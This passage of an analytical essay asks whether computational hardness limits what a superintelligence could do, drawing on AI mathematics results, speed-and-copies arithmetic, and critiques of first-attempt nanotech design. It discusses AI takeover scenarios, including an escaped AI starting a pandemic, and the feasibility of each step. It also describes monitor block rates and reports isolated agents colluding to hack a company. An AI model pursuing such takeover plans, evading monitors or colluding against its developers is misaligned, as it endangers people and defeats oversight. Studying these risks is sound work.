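AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure without searching through possible folds for the best one. DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 protein structures that researchers had determined by experiment. Given a new protein, the program first looks up similar sequences, mostly from other species. If two positions in the chain have tended to change together during evolution, they probably touch, because a change in one has to fit the other. A neural network combines these clues with patterns learned from known structures, then outputs a position for each atom and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

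In 2020 AlphaFold 2 was entered in a contest to predict protein structures that experimenters had determined but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, on a scale where about 90 is comparable with experimental results.

AlphaFold 2 is still unreliable for some proteins. When DeepMind applied it to nearly all human proteins, it made high-confidence predictions for only 58% of the amino acids. Many of the others belong to stretches that have no fixed shape, so there was no single right answer. AlphaFold 2 also does worse on proteins with few known relatives. It usually predicts one shape for a protein that switches between several, and it is poor at predicting what happens when a single amino acid changes. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to small molecules such as drugs, but it sometimes predicts a structure for stretches that have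 none.

These failures have little to do with the number of possible folds. A long protein with thousands of known relatives can be easier to predict than a short one with none, even though the long one has vastly more possible shapes. The critics are right that AlphaFold hasn't solved the general problem, and under strong limits no superintelligence could solve it efficiently. But biologists mostly wanted the shapes of proteins that exist, and anyone with enough data and the right method could approximate many of those well.

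### Finding proofs and checking them

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so computation may limit it more than other sciences. Provability is undecidable in general, and deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, the problem in Gödel's letter, is NP-complete. So under strong limits, no efficient method can find every short proof. But a proof is a witness, and a computer can easily check one written out in full in a language such as Lean.

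Mathematicians have nevertheless taken up AI quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that they acknowledged using it in a quarter of new mathematics preprints in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and credited it with a substantial contribution in 6%.

Early claims that AI had solved open problems were unreliable. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found existing solutions that the maintainer of the problem list had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. But in May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about distances between points, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

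On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, mostly the work of another unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, or roughly eleven for each family it published. Mathematicians can ignore the failures, much as an attacker can skip the hard targets. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service.

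### How much of it is correct?

By late November, about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's collection had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable. But he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about those not formalized in Lean.

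OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of publication. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used by the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

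Even a valid Lean proof can leave doubt about what the model has proved. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem that asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code didn't match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

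OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical object, which it called part of another Millennium Prize problem. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem statement specifically excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI's model proved.

The evidence is better for the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about a function tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he and the company's model Claude had developed in about six weeks. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code.

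The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly the formal version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of the proof's arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Before awarding the prize, the Clay Mathematics Institute also requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

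OpenAI's model could skip problems it found too hard, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test for AI. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that a week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof in about 2035. One success doesn't show how many other famous problems would remain unsolved after the same effort, but it shows that a problem mathematicians failed to solve for more than 160 years can still be within reach of a better searcher.

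### New theorems about the limits themselves

Some of the new results concern complexity theory itself. OpenAI announced its refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic later released its own. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two complexity theorists, treats the hypothesis as false, although its author had not checked the proof himself. Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, will be among the theorists studying the proof with OpenAI.

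OpenAI's algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in a number of steps that grows roughly as 2 to the power

C · n · log log n / √(log n),

where C is a constant. Divided by n, this exponent shrinks towards zero as n increases, so the algorithm eventually beats cⁿ for every c greater than 1. But the exponent shrinks extremely slowly. With C set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, it is about 1.05n for a thousand variables, which is worse than trying all 2ⁿ combinations. For a million variables it is 0.97n, and even for 10³⁰ variables it is still about two-thirds of n. OpenAI itself cautions that practical improvements will need much more research, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*.

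The recent results leave P versus NP open, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains. After the Riemann proof, prediction market odds that P versus NP will be settled before 2028 rose from 5% to above 50% in a week, though Mowshowitz considers the jump an overreaction.

Other results support the critics' premise. An internal Claude model has produced a claimed proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. It implies that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the table's size. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that a computer has checked the proof but that, according to Anthropic's documentation, no human mathematician has.

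OpenAI's collection also includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which would show that some known approximations are the best possible. For example, an efficient algorithm can divide a network's nodes into two groups so that the number of links between the groups is at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true and P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage, including any used by an AI that proved the conjecture.

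### Research that no program can grade

Proofs suit AI because a program can check every attempt. Mowshowitz quotes the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. Much of science has no such test. A researcher has to choose a worthwhile question, decide what evidence would answer it and notice when an approach has failed.

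Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested these abilities on two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 for model usage and further credits for experiments. The agent could use the web, but it couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't public. The papers' authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

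The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents suggested directions much like the authors' own but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same failures.

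The test covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the results, and they might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues accepted this risk of bias because ordinary peer review is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

This is good evidence that AI models in the summer of 2026 managed open-ended projects poorly, but it is not evidence that computational hardness was the reason. The agents failed by stopping early, misjudging what counts as a finding and ignoring instructions. Human researchers with no special ability to solve NP-hard problems had completed both projects, so a better model might too.

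People may also have supplied some of the judgement in AI's successes. Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right setting before Claude overtook him. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas in its Navier–Stokes proof. It also reports that OpenAI denies this.

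### Missing data and slow experiments

Science also faces two limits that would remain even if P = NP. A researcher may lack the data to answer a question, and collecting the data may take a long time. Because of these limits, critics are often right that a superintelligence couldn't make new scientific discoveries by thinking alone, but the limits don't come from complexity theory.

Arguments about AI can easily confuse computation with data. Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that when many variables interact in an open environment, there are more possible outcomes than any physically possible computer could evaluate. But he adds that language models learn from human writing to focus on what is relevant. AlphaFold similarly avoids an impossible search by learning from known proteins.

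This kind of learning can extract only what the data contain. Biologists had spent about half a century collecting the structures that DeepMind used to train AlphaFold. If two theories predict the same result for every experiment so far, thinking more about those results may give us reason to prefer the simpler theory, but it cannot show which one is true. Even with unlimited computing power, reasoning therefore has diminishing returns once it has worked out most of what the existing data imply.

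Computed results in physics also need confirmation by experiment. The head of Physical Superintelligence, a start-up that uses AI for research, contrasts this with mathematics in UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*. An employee of the company used a Claude model to prove a conjecture about quantum computing, and a computer could check the proof.

Better thinking can make experiments more informative. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each culture takes a day to grow. Testing one compound a day would take about 512 days on average. A cleverer researcher could give each compound a ten-digit binary number and prepare ten mixtures, one for each digit. Each mixture would contain every compound with a 1 in that position. If the compounds don't interfere with one another, the right compound's number has a 1 in each position where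 the mixture kills the bacterium and a 0 in the others, so the researcher can identify it after a single day.

The calculation is trivial, so computational hardness is not an obstacle. But even a superintelligence would need at least ten yes-or-no results to be sure of finding the compound, because nine results can distinguish only 512 possibilities. It would also have to wait for the cultures to grow.

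Intelligence helps much less with some experiments. If a drug causes a serious side effect in one patient in a thousand, a trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including even one case. An AI with enough money could recruit them all at once. But if the side effect appears only after five years, the trial has to last five years, unless the AI can find an earlier sign of the damage or already has data from a similar drug.

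## What do speed, copies and better thinking each add when hard problems stay hard?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, illustrates the three forms with a baker who could improve by baking a cake faster, making more cakes or making better ones.

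Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually build the other two. Until then, they are good at different tasks, and hard problems limit them in different ways.

### What a million times more computing buys

Speed and copies both add computing power. How much this helps depends on how quickly the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

| Steps needed | With a million times more computing | With a million copies, each a million times faster |
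|---|---|---|
| n | n can be a million times larger | n can be a trillion times larger |
| n³ | n can be 100 times larger | n can be 10,000 times larger |
| 1.01ⁿ | n can rise by about 1,390 | n can rise by about 2,780 |
| 2ⁿ | n can rise by about 20 | n can rise by about 40 |

The last row describes exhaustive search, such as trying every setting of n switches. Each extra switch doubles the work, and a million is about 2²⁰, so a million times more computing handles only 20 more switches. Exhaustive search is easy to divide among copies, so a million copies that are each a million times faster provide a trillion times more computing, but that handles only 40 more switches in total.

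The critics are right about searches like this, but some exponential problems grow much more slowly. If the work grows as 1.01ⁿ, the same extra computing adds more than a thousand to n. Many everyday tasks belong in the first row. For example, the time needed to read a report or check a fully written-out proof is roughly proportional to its length.

### Thinking faster

Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's example of a simulated human brain. At ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The second figure is arithmetic, since eight hours multiplied by a million is about 900 years of uninterrupted thought.

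Such a mind wouldn't have to solve any problem that people can't. Someone who read one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years to read a mathematical proof of 17 million lines, while a mind ten thousand times faster would take less than five hours. Copies would be a poor substitute for speed if each part of the proof made sense only to a reader who had understood the earlier parts.

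Bostrom points out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor goes through billions of cycles. The brain compensates by doing many things at once, but that helps little in a long calculation where each step needs the result of the last. A single thought may take an AI an enormous number of cycles, so its speed advantage over a person may be smaller than the ten-million-fold difference in hardware. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a powerful AI that absorbs information and acts roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as people, and adds that the physical world or the software it works with may slow it down.

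Suppose a researcher spends 60 days of a 100-day project thinking and 40 waiting for experiments. Thinking 100 times as fast would shorten the project to 40.6 days. Thinking a million times as fast would save only another 14 hours.

If an agent speeds up but its surroundings do not, it receives less new information for each hour of its own thinking. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) argues that its decisions should still improve, because it can reflect more on what it has observed. But he suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information. Sandberg (2018) points out that fast decisions may rest on little data, so they aren't necessarily better.

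Distance slows collaboration between very fast minds because signals can't travel faster than light. A signal takes at least 0.067 seconds to reach the other side of the world, which would feel like 18 and a half hours to a mind running a million times faster than ours. Bostrom therefore expects that very fast minds working together would run on computers in the same building.

Speed is most valuable in digital work that gives quick feedback, and in contests where the opponent is slow to respond. At 100 times human speed, an attacker gets more than three months of thinking time for every day a company takes to install a security fix. Strong limits don't weaken a risk argument that only assumes an AI can do ordinary tasks much faster than people, but an argument fails if it relies on speed alone to get through an exponential search.

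### How many copies?

Training a large AI model takes far more computing than running it, so the hardware that trained a model can afterwards run a great many copies. Holden Karnofsky made an early estimate of the number in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He considered an AI able to do more or less any intellectual task a person can, and assumed that it would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computing used for training would then be enough for

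10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of running time, or about 300 million years. That is 300 million copies running for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

The estimate divides one uncertain number by another, so a tenfold error in either changes the answer tenfold. Karnofsky based both numbers on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, for an AI arriving in about 2036. His figure for running one copy was a tenth of the report's central estimate, but he thought using the report's central figures throughout would give even more copies.

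Amodei, writing more recently, expects that by about 2027 the hardware used to train a model will be able to run millions of copies of it. If that means three million copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, they could do as much thinking as 30 to 300 million people. The top of that range matches Karnofsky's estimate, but Amodei's date is nine years earlier. Both calculations assume that the AI can do the work of a skilled person, so neither can be used to predict when such an AI will exist.

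Companies already run large numbers of agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by themselves. In August 2026, about 30,000 were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic could presumably run many more, since its hardware also trains new models and serves customers. The 30,000 agents made more than a billion decisions that month, about one every 80 seconds per agent.

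People cannot check decisions at that rate. An automated monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out and blocks about one decision in 47,000. A second system looks at completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a human.

### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Copies are most useful when each can finish its own piece of the work without waiting for the others. In Anthropic's search for software flaws, for example, each run started from a different file. An AI could also assign one copy to each target of an attack, or to each conversation with a voter. A million copies would then do nearly a million times as much work as one.

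Most large projects also have a part that can't be divided. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how severely this part limits the gain from extra processors. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence, and k copies share the rest equally, they finish the whole job faster than one copy by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

When s is 5%, 19 copies finish ten times as fast as one, and 100 copies about 17 times as fast. No number of copies can finish more than 20 times as fast.

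The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code is the new bottleneck at Anthropic. If programmers once spent four days writing code for every day they spent reviewing it, instant writing would make them only five times as fast. A company can escape this limit by letting AI review the code too, but then its staff know less about what they are building.

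A fast mind also avoids the overhead of communication between copies. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone looking up a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. The guide concludes that a fast mind can do almost anything a comparable group can. An exception is a group whose members have different knowledge and ways of thinking.

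Copies of the same model may lack that variety. Suppose 101 copies vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is no better than asking one copy. If their errors are independent but each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2% of the time, so adding voters makes the answer worse.

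Adding agents can also make results worse in practice. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single AI agents with several kinds of team that had the same total computing. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, teams with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Teams have to use some of their computing to communicate, which leaves less for the task. The results may not apply to teams with much more computing, which could communicate and still have enough left for the task.

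Human groups also depend on good coordination. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes a 2010 study in which groups solved visual puzzles, negotiated over resources and played checkers against a computer. Their success depended more on how well members coordinated than on members' average or highest intelligence.

Copies may cooperate more easily than people. Bostrom notes that they could share the same goals and, in some designs, the same memories, while a human organisation has to persuade its members to cooperate. Agents may also cooperate against their developers' wishes. According to the testing organisation METR, hundreds of about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents joined in hacking the start-up Hugging Face in July 2026. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused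 some training afterwards.

People disagree about how much a huge number of extra minds would speed up research. Bostrom imagines an Earth-like planet with a million times as many people. If one person in ten billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, the planet would have 700,000 of them living at once, and he expects it to produce new ideas at a furious rate. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* replies that there may be a thousand times as many composers today as in Mozart's time, and with better training, but there aren't a thousand Mozarts. By the commenter's count, the number of major advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably grew by about as much, so the total number of major advances hardly changed.

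The commenter blames poor organisation, because scientists can't keep up with most of what their colleagues publish. AI copies that could read everything might not have this problem. But others in the discussion think earlier scientists made the easy discoveries first, in which case copies would face the same rising difficulty as people. One of them worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and recalls that the first experiments were fairly simple but each later one was much harder than the last. If extra scientists added nothing, science should be able to keep up its present pace with as few scientists as it had in 1700, and the graphene researcher doubts that it could.

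These explanations are hard to tell apart, since both predict less progress per scientist. Either way, we can't assume that a million times as many researchers would make a million times as many discoveries.

Arguments that rely on copies are stronger when the harm consists of many separate tasks, such as defrauding individuals or attacking thousands of companies. Strong limits barely affect those arguments, because no copy has to do anything that a skilled person couldn't. Copies add much less to a plan in which each step depends on the one before.

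### Thinking better

Better methods can help far more than speed or copies. If exhaustive search takes 2ⁿ steps and a cleverer method takes n³, then at n = 100 the search needs about 10³⁰ steps and the cleverer method needs a million. The search would need a trillion machines, each a trillion times faster, to finish as quickly as the cleverer method does on one ordinary machine.

Strong complexity limits matter most for better thinking, because they rule out an efficient algorithm that solves every instance of an NP-hard problem. But these conjectured limits rarely bound how well a heuristic could do on the particular instances an AI meets.

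In principle, a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any program by hand, so a quality superintelligence couldn't compute anything that this person couldn't. *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes fun of this reassurance by imagining an ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks. The ant might come to understand human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks, and no such ant will ever exist.

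Bostrom compares the gap between a quality superintelligence and people to the gap between people and elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Neuron count alone doesn't explain that gap, since elephants have about 267 billion neurons and people about 86 billion. Branwen's essay uses neuron counts to argue that diminishing returns don't prevent large effects. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but is worse at catching mice than you might expect. A person has 113 times as many as a cat, and people have transformed the planet. The comparison is loose, because people owe much of their power to language and to knowledge passed down from earlier generations, but it shows that an improvement in thinking can be worth having even when it takes a lot of resources.

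Performance on some tasks, such as checkers, can no longer improve. Hutter contrasts noughts and crosses, where perfect play is easy to learn, with chess, where nobody can feasibly compute perfect play and programs can keep improving.

Hutter also discusses a formal measure of intelligence that averages an agent's performance over all computable environments. Intelligence by this measure has an upper limit, reached by AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run exactly. Nobody knows how far below that limit people are. Hutter doubts that we are close, though he can't rule it out. If we are, even an AI with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than us but not incomprehensible, provided it took in information about as fast as we do.

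Progress in AI offers some evidence that its heuristics can still improve. One test gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and that fifteen months later they did so well that the test was no longer useful for comparing them. But the published results provide an answer to check against. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no such answer, and although they did all the engineering, they failed to produce research that the original authors would accept.

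Bostrom expects better thinking to matter most for problems whose parts all affect one another, so nobody can solve and check them one piece at a time. He suggests that some kinds of strategy and some scientific breakthroughs may be like this. More copies would help little with such problems, and extra speed might not be enough.

Complexity theory is also least useful for estimating how much better a superintelligence could be at these tasks. For MAX-3SAT or a sound cipher, strong limits specify precisely what an efficient method cannot guarantee. But planning a coup, like taking over the world, isn't a precisely stated problem, so nobody can calculate the best possible plan and measure how far short of it people fall. We therefore need evidence about strategy to judge whether a superintelligence would be a vastly better strategist.

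## Could a superintelligence design a decisive technology that works the first time?

Better thinking might let an AI invent new technology in a way that faster thinking or more copies could not. An inventor normally builds a prototype, watches it fail and tries again, and faster thinking doesn't shorten the building or the testing. In first-attempt design, an AI would replace this process with computation, so that the technology works the first time someone builds it. If the technology were decisive, meaning that whoever had it first could overpower everyone else, the AI could win before people noticed a threat.

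Critics of AI risk have one of their better arguments here, because the computing needed to predict exactly how new molecules and materials will behave grows exponentially with the size of the system.

### Victory within days

Yudkowsky described the best-known scenario of this kind in 2022. In it, a superintelligence designs molecules by computation and gets people who don't know they are working for an AI to make and combine them. The molecules form a microscopic factory, which builds better machinery that copies itself, spreads around the world and kills everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since a real one might think of something better. If every step worked the first time, the plan might take only days or weeks. He also expects a superintelligence to need much less evidence than people do, although working out what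 the evidence implies can be intractable.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a slower story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI called Sable escapes from its developer, gathers money and computing power, and starts a pandemic that makes people depend on its help. According to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Sable stops needing people once it has either enough automated factories or nanotechnology. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the nanotechnology arrives about three years into the story, after roughly a week of rapid experiments. The story still includes one difficult biological design, the disease, which spreads as Sable intended.

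*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It*, says the book's argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology. It still predicts that a superintelligence would develop something at least as powerful, on the grounds that such engineering is mainly a problem of thinking and that the testing would be short.

Much of their evidence concerns what is physically possible. Algae, for example, are microscopic solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day. The researcher Robert Freitas calculated in 1998 that an artificial blood cell made of diamond-like material could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one of the same volume. These examples show what matter can do, but not how much computing or testing it would take to find a working design. The authors concede that a first idea for a very new and complex design will almost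 certainly run into problems.

### The cost of exact chemistry

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of Yudkowsky's scenario. It starts with a problem from titotal's field, calculating a material's band gap. The band gap is a range of energies that the material's electrons cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and helps make transistors work.

In principle, a physicist can calculate the band gap exactly by solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. But every electron affects every other, so the calculation has to keep track of all their positions together. Suppose it allows only ten positions along each of the three dimensions of space. One electron then has 1,000 possible positions, and N electrons have

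1,000^N = 10^(3N)

combinations. The basic unit of table salt has 28 electrons, which gives 10⁸⁴ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists therefore use approximations. One of the simplest, LDA, treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform sea of electrons. A more accurate method, GW, describes their interactions in more detail. The number of steps grows roughly as N³ for LDA and N⁴ for GW. titotal supposes that a 128-core computer needs one minute for an LDA calculation with 100 electrons, and ignores other differences between the methods.

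| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | over 16 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

Theorists count both growth rates as efficient, but GW is impractical for 10,000 electrons on this computer. With a million times more computing power, GW could handle about 32 times as many electrons in the same time.

The extra computing wouldn't make either approximation more accurate. LDA often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. In a 2006 comparison, the best version of GW was still wrong by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. titotal concludes that no current method can guarantee an answer within 1% for every material.

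A large quantum computer would help with some of these calculations, because it could efficiently simulate how a group of electrons changes over time. But finding the electrons' lowest-energy state is at least as hard as any problem in NP, so under strong limits even a quantum computer has no efficient method that works for every material. This may matter less to an engineer than it seems, because a material whose lowest-energy state is that hard to find may itself get stuck in another state, as the soap film did, and would make an unreliable component.

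Physicists still find rough calculations useful. They can simulate thousands of candidate materials with little compute, discard 90% of them, apply a more accurate method to the rest, and make only the last few in a laboratory. This process tolerates errors because laboratory tests catch them. An AI relying on first-attempt design would have to do without those tests.

### Five steps

titotal divides Yudkowsky's scenario into five steps and guesses whether an AI could complete each within a few tries, with almost no experiments.

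| What the AI has to do | titotal's guess |
|---|---|
| Persuade people to do the laboratory work | Feasible, with a small risk of discovery that the AI cannot eliminate |
| Design a first factory made of proteins | Unlikely to be feasible |
| Use it to build a better factory | Not feasible without mistakes, but the mistakes would do the plan little harm |
| Design a weapon that works on everyone | Probably infeasible |
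| Coordinate its use across the whole planet | Probably infeasible |

The second step is much harder than predicting how a protein folds. The AI would also need to know how the folded protein responds to forces and to other molecules. If the factory received its instructions as electrical signals, the AI would also have to predict the protein's electrical properties, which would again require the quantum calculations. Each prediction would depend on another uncertain prediction.

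titotal puts the chance that at least one step is infeasible without experiments above 99%. That is a high figure for a set of guesses. If the second, fourth and fifth steps were the only doubtful ones and their chances were independent, each would need almost an 80% chance of being infeasible. The chances are probably not independent, because a better way to approximate the behaviour of large molecules would help with both the factory and the weapon. Anyone who thinks such a method might exist should put the total below 99%.

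titotal doesn't conclude that takeover is infeasible, and doubts that a real AI would choose this plan. But Yudkowsky had thought about the problem for two decades when he offered the plan as a lower bound, so titotal thinks its failure makes it more plausible that other plans would fail too.

Defenders of the scenario can always reply that a superintelligence would think of something else, but this is unconvincing without some reason to think that another way exists. titotal illustrates the problem with a deliberately absurd claim, that an AI in a box could kill everyone within a minute by creating a burst of gamma rays. Physics rules this out, but someone could still insist that the AI would find another way to kill everyone in that time.

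### Easier designs and better approximations

One such reason is that an AI can use mechanisms that nature or human engineers have already tested. There is already evidence about what these mechanisms do, whereas a new weapon might fail in ways that nobody could calculate in advance. The AI also doesn't need to kill everybody in the same second to take over. Without that requirement, most of the difficulty in titotal's last two steps disappears, although a slower attack gives people time to respond.

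The designer can also choose parts whose behaviour is easier to calculate. If the parts of a tiny machine are large, rigid and slow enough, chemical bonds are unlikely to break or form by accident. The designer can then use mechanical models that ignore individual electrons, and the number of steps may grow only as N². Programmers gain the same advantage when they write code with a proof in mind. Choosing easier parts helps less with the first factory, because the AI would have to build it from proteins, which are flexible and held in shape by weak forces.

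Better approximations are another possibility. One reader replied to titotal that AlphaFold had made a similar leap with proteins, and another asked whether physicists would still be using GW in a hundred years. titotal answered that success with one problem doesn't imply success with another, and that AlphaFold's accuracy is closer to 90% than to 99.9%. AlphaFold also learned from experimental data. Programs that learn to predict the properties of materials often train on approximate calculations, so they reproduce their errors.

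Strong limits don't settle this disagreement. They rule out an efficient method that is accurate for every possible material, but a method that worked for a few thousand useful ones would be enough for most engineering. Nobody knows how accurate such a method could be. titotal's figures show what physicists could calculate at the time, and a superintelligence might do considerably better.

### Proteins that work in the first batch

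Protein design offers a partial test, because researchers already design new molecules on computers and then test whether they work. Protein design is the reverse of predicting a protein's fold, since the designer starts with a shape or a task and looks for a sequence of amino acids that will fold into that shape or perform that task. A chain of 100 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences.

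In 2002 Niles Pierce and Erik Winfree proved that a standard version of protein design is NP-hard. The protein's backbone is fixed, and the designer chooses an amino acid and its orientation at each position to minimize the total energy. Each pair of choices contributes to that total. Under strong limits, no efficient method can find the lowest-energy design for every backbone.

But designers need only a sequence that folds properly and does its job, not the lowest possible energy, and many sequences may work. In 2025 Martin Pacesa and colleagues published BindCraft, a program that designs proteins to bind to a chosen target. BindCraft starts with a poor sequence, uses AlphaFold 2 to predict how it would fold and bind, and changes the sequence step by step to improve the prediction. It then discards designs that fail further checks. When the researchers made small batches of the remaining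 designs, 10% to 100% of them bound, depending on the target.

Antibodies are harder to design because they bind through flexible loops. Also in 2025, the company Chai Discovery reported that its program Chai-2 had designed up to 20 antibodies or similar molecules for each of 52 targets. According to the company, about 16% of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests, and half of the targets had at least one design that bound. The company also reported that the work took less than two weeks from design to test results.

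If each design had an independent 16% chance of working, a batch of 20 would include at least one success about 97% of the time. The actual figure of 50% suggests that some targets are much harder for the program than others. Trying more designs of the same kind would help only a little with the hard targets.

An enzyme has to speed up a chemical reaction as well as bind to something, so a few of its key atoms must be positioned very precisely. In 2025 Dina Listov and colleagues used computers to design enzymes for a reaction that natural enzymes didn't evolve to perform. The best was about a hundred times as efficient as earlier computer-designed enzymes, without the usual rounds of random mutation and selection to improve it.

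These results are evidence against the idea that an NP-hard design problem always requires long trial and error. But passing the binding tests meant only that a protein stuck to its target in the laboratory. It may still be useless as a drug, for example because the body removes it too quickly. None of the designers in these projects attempted a machine with many moving parts, a factory that follows instructions, or anything that copies itself. They also made several candidates and kept the ones that worked, so even their best results relied on an experiment.

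### One attempt or a few

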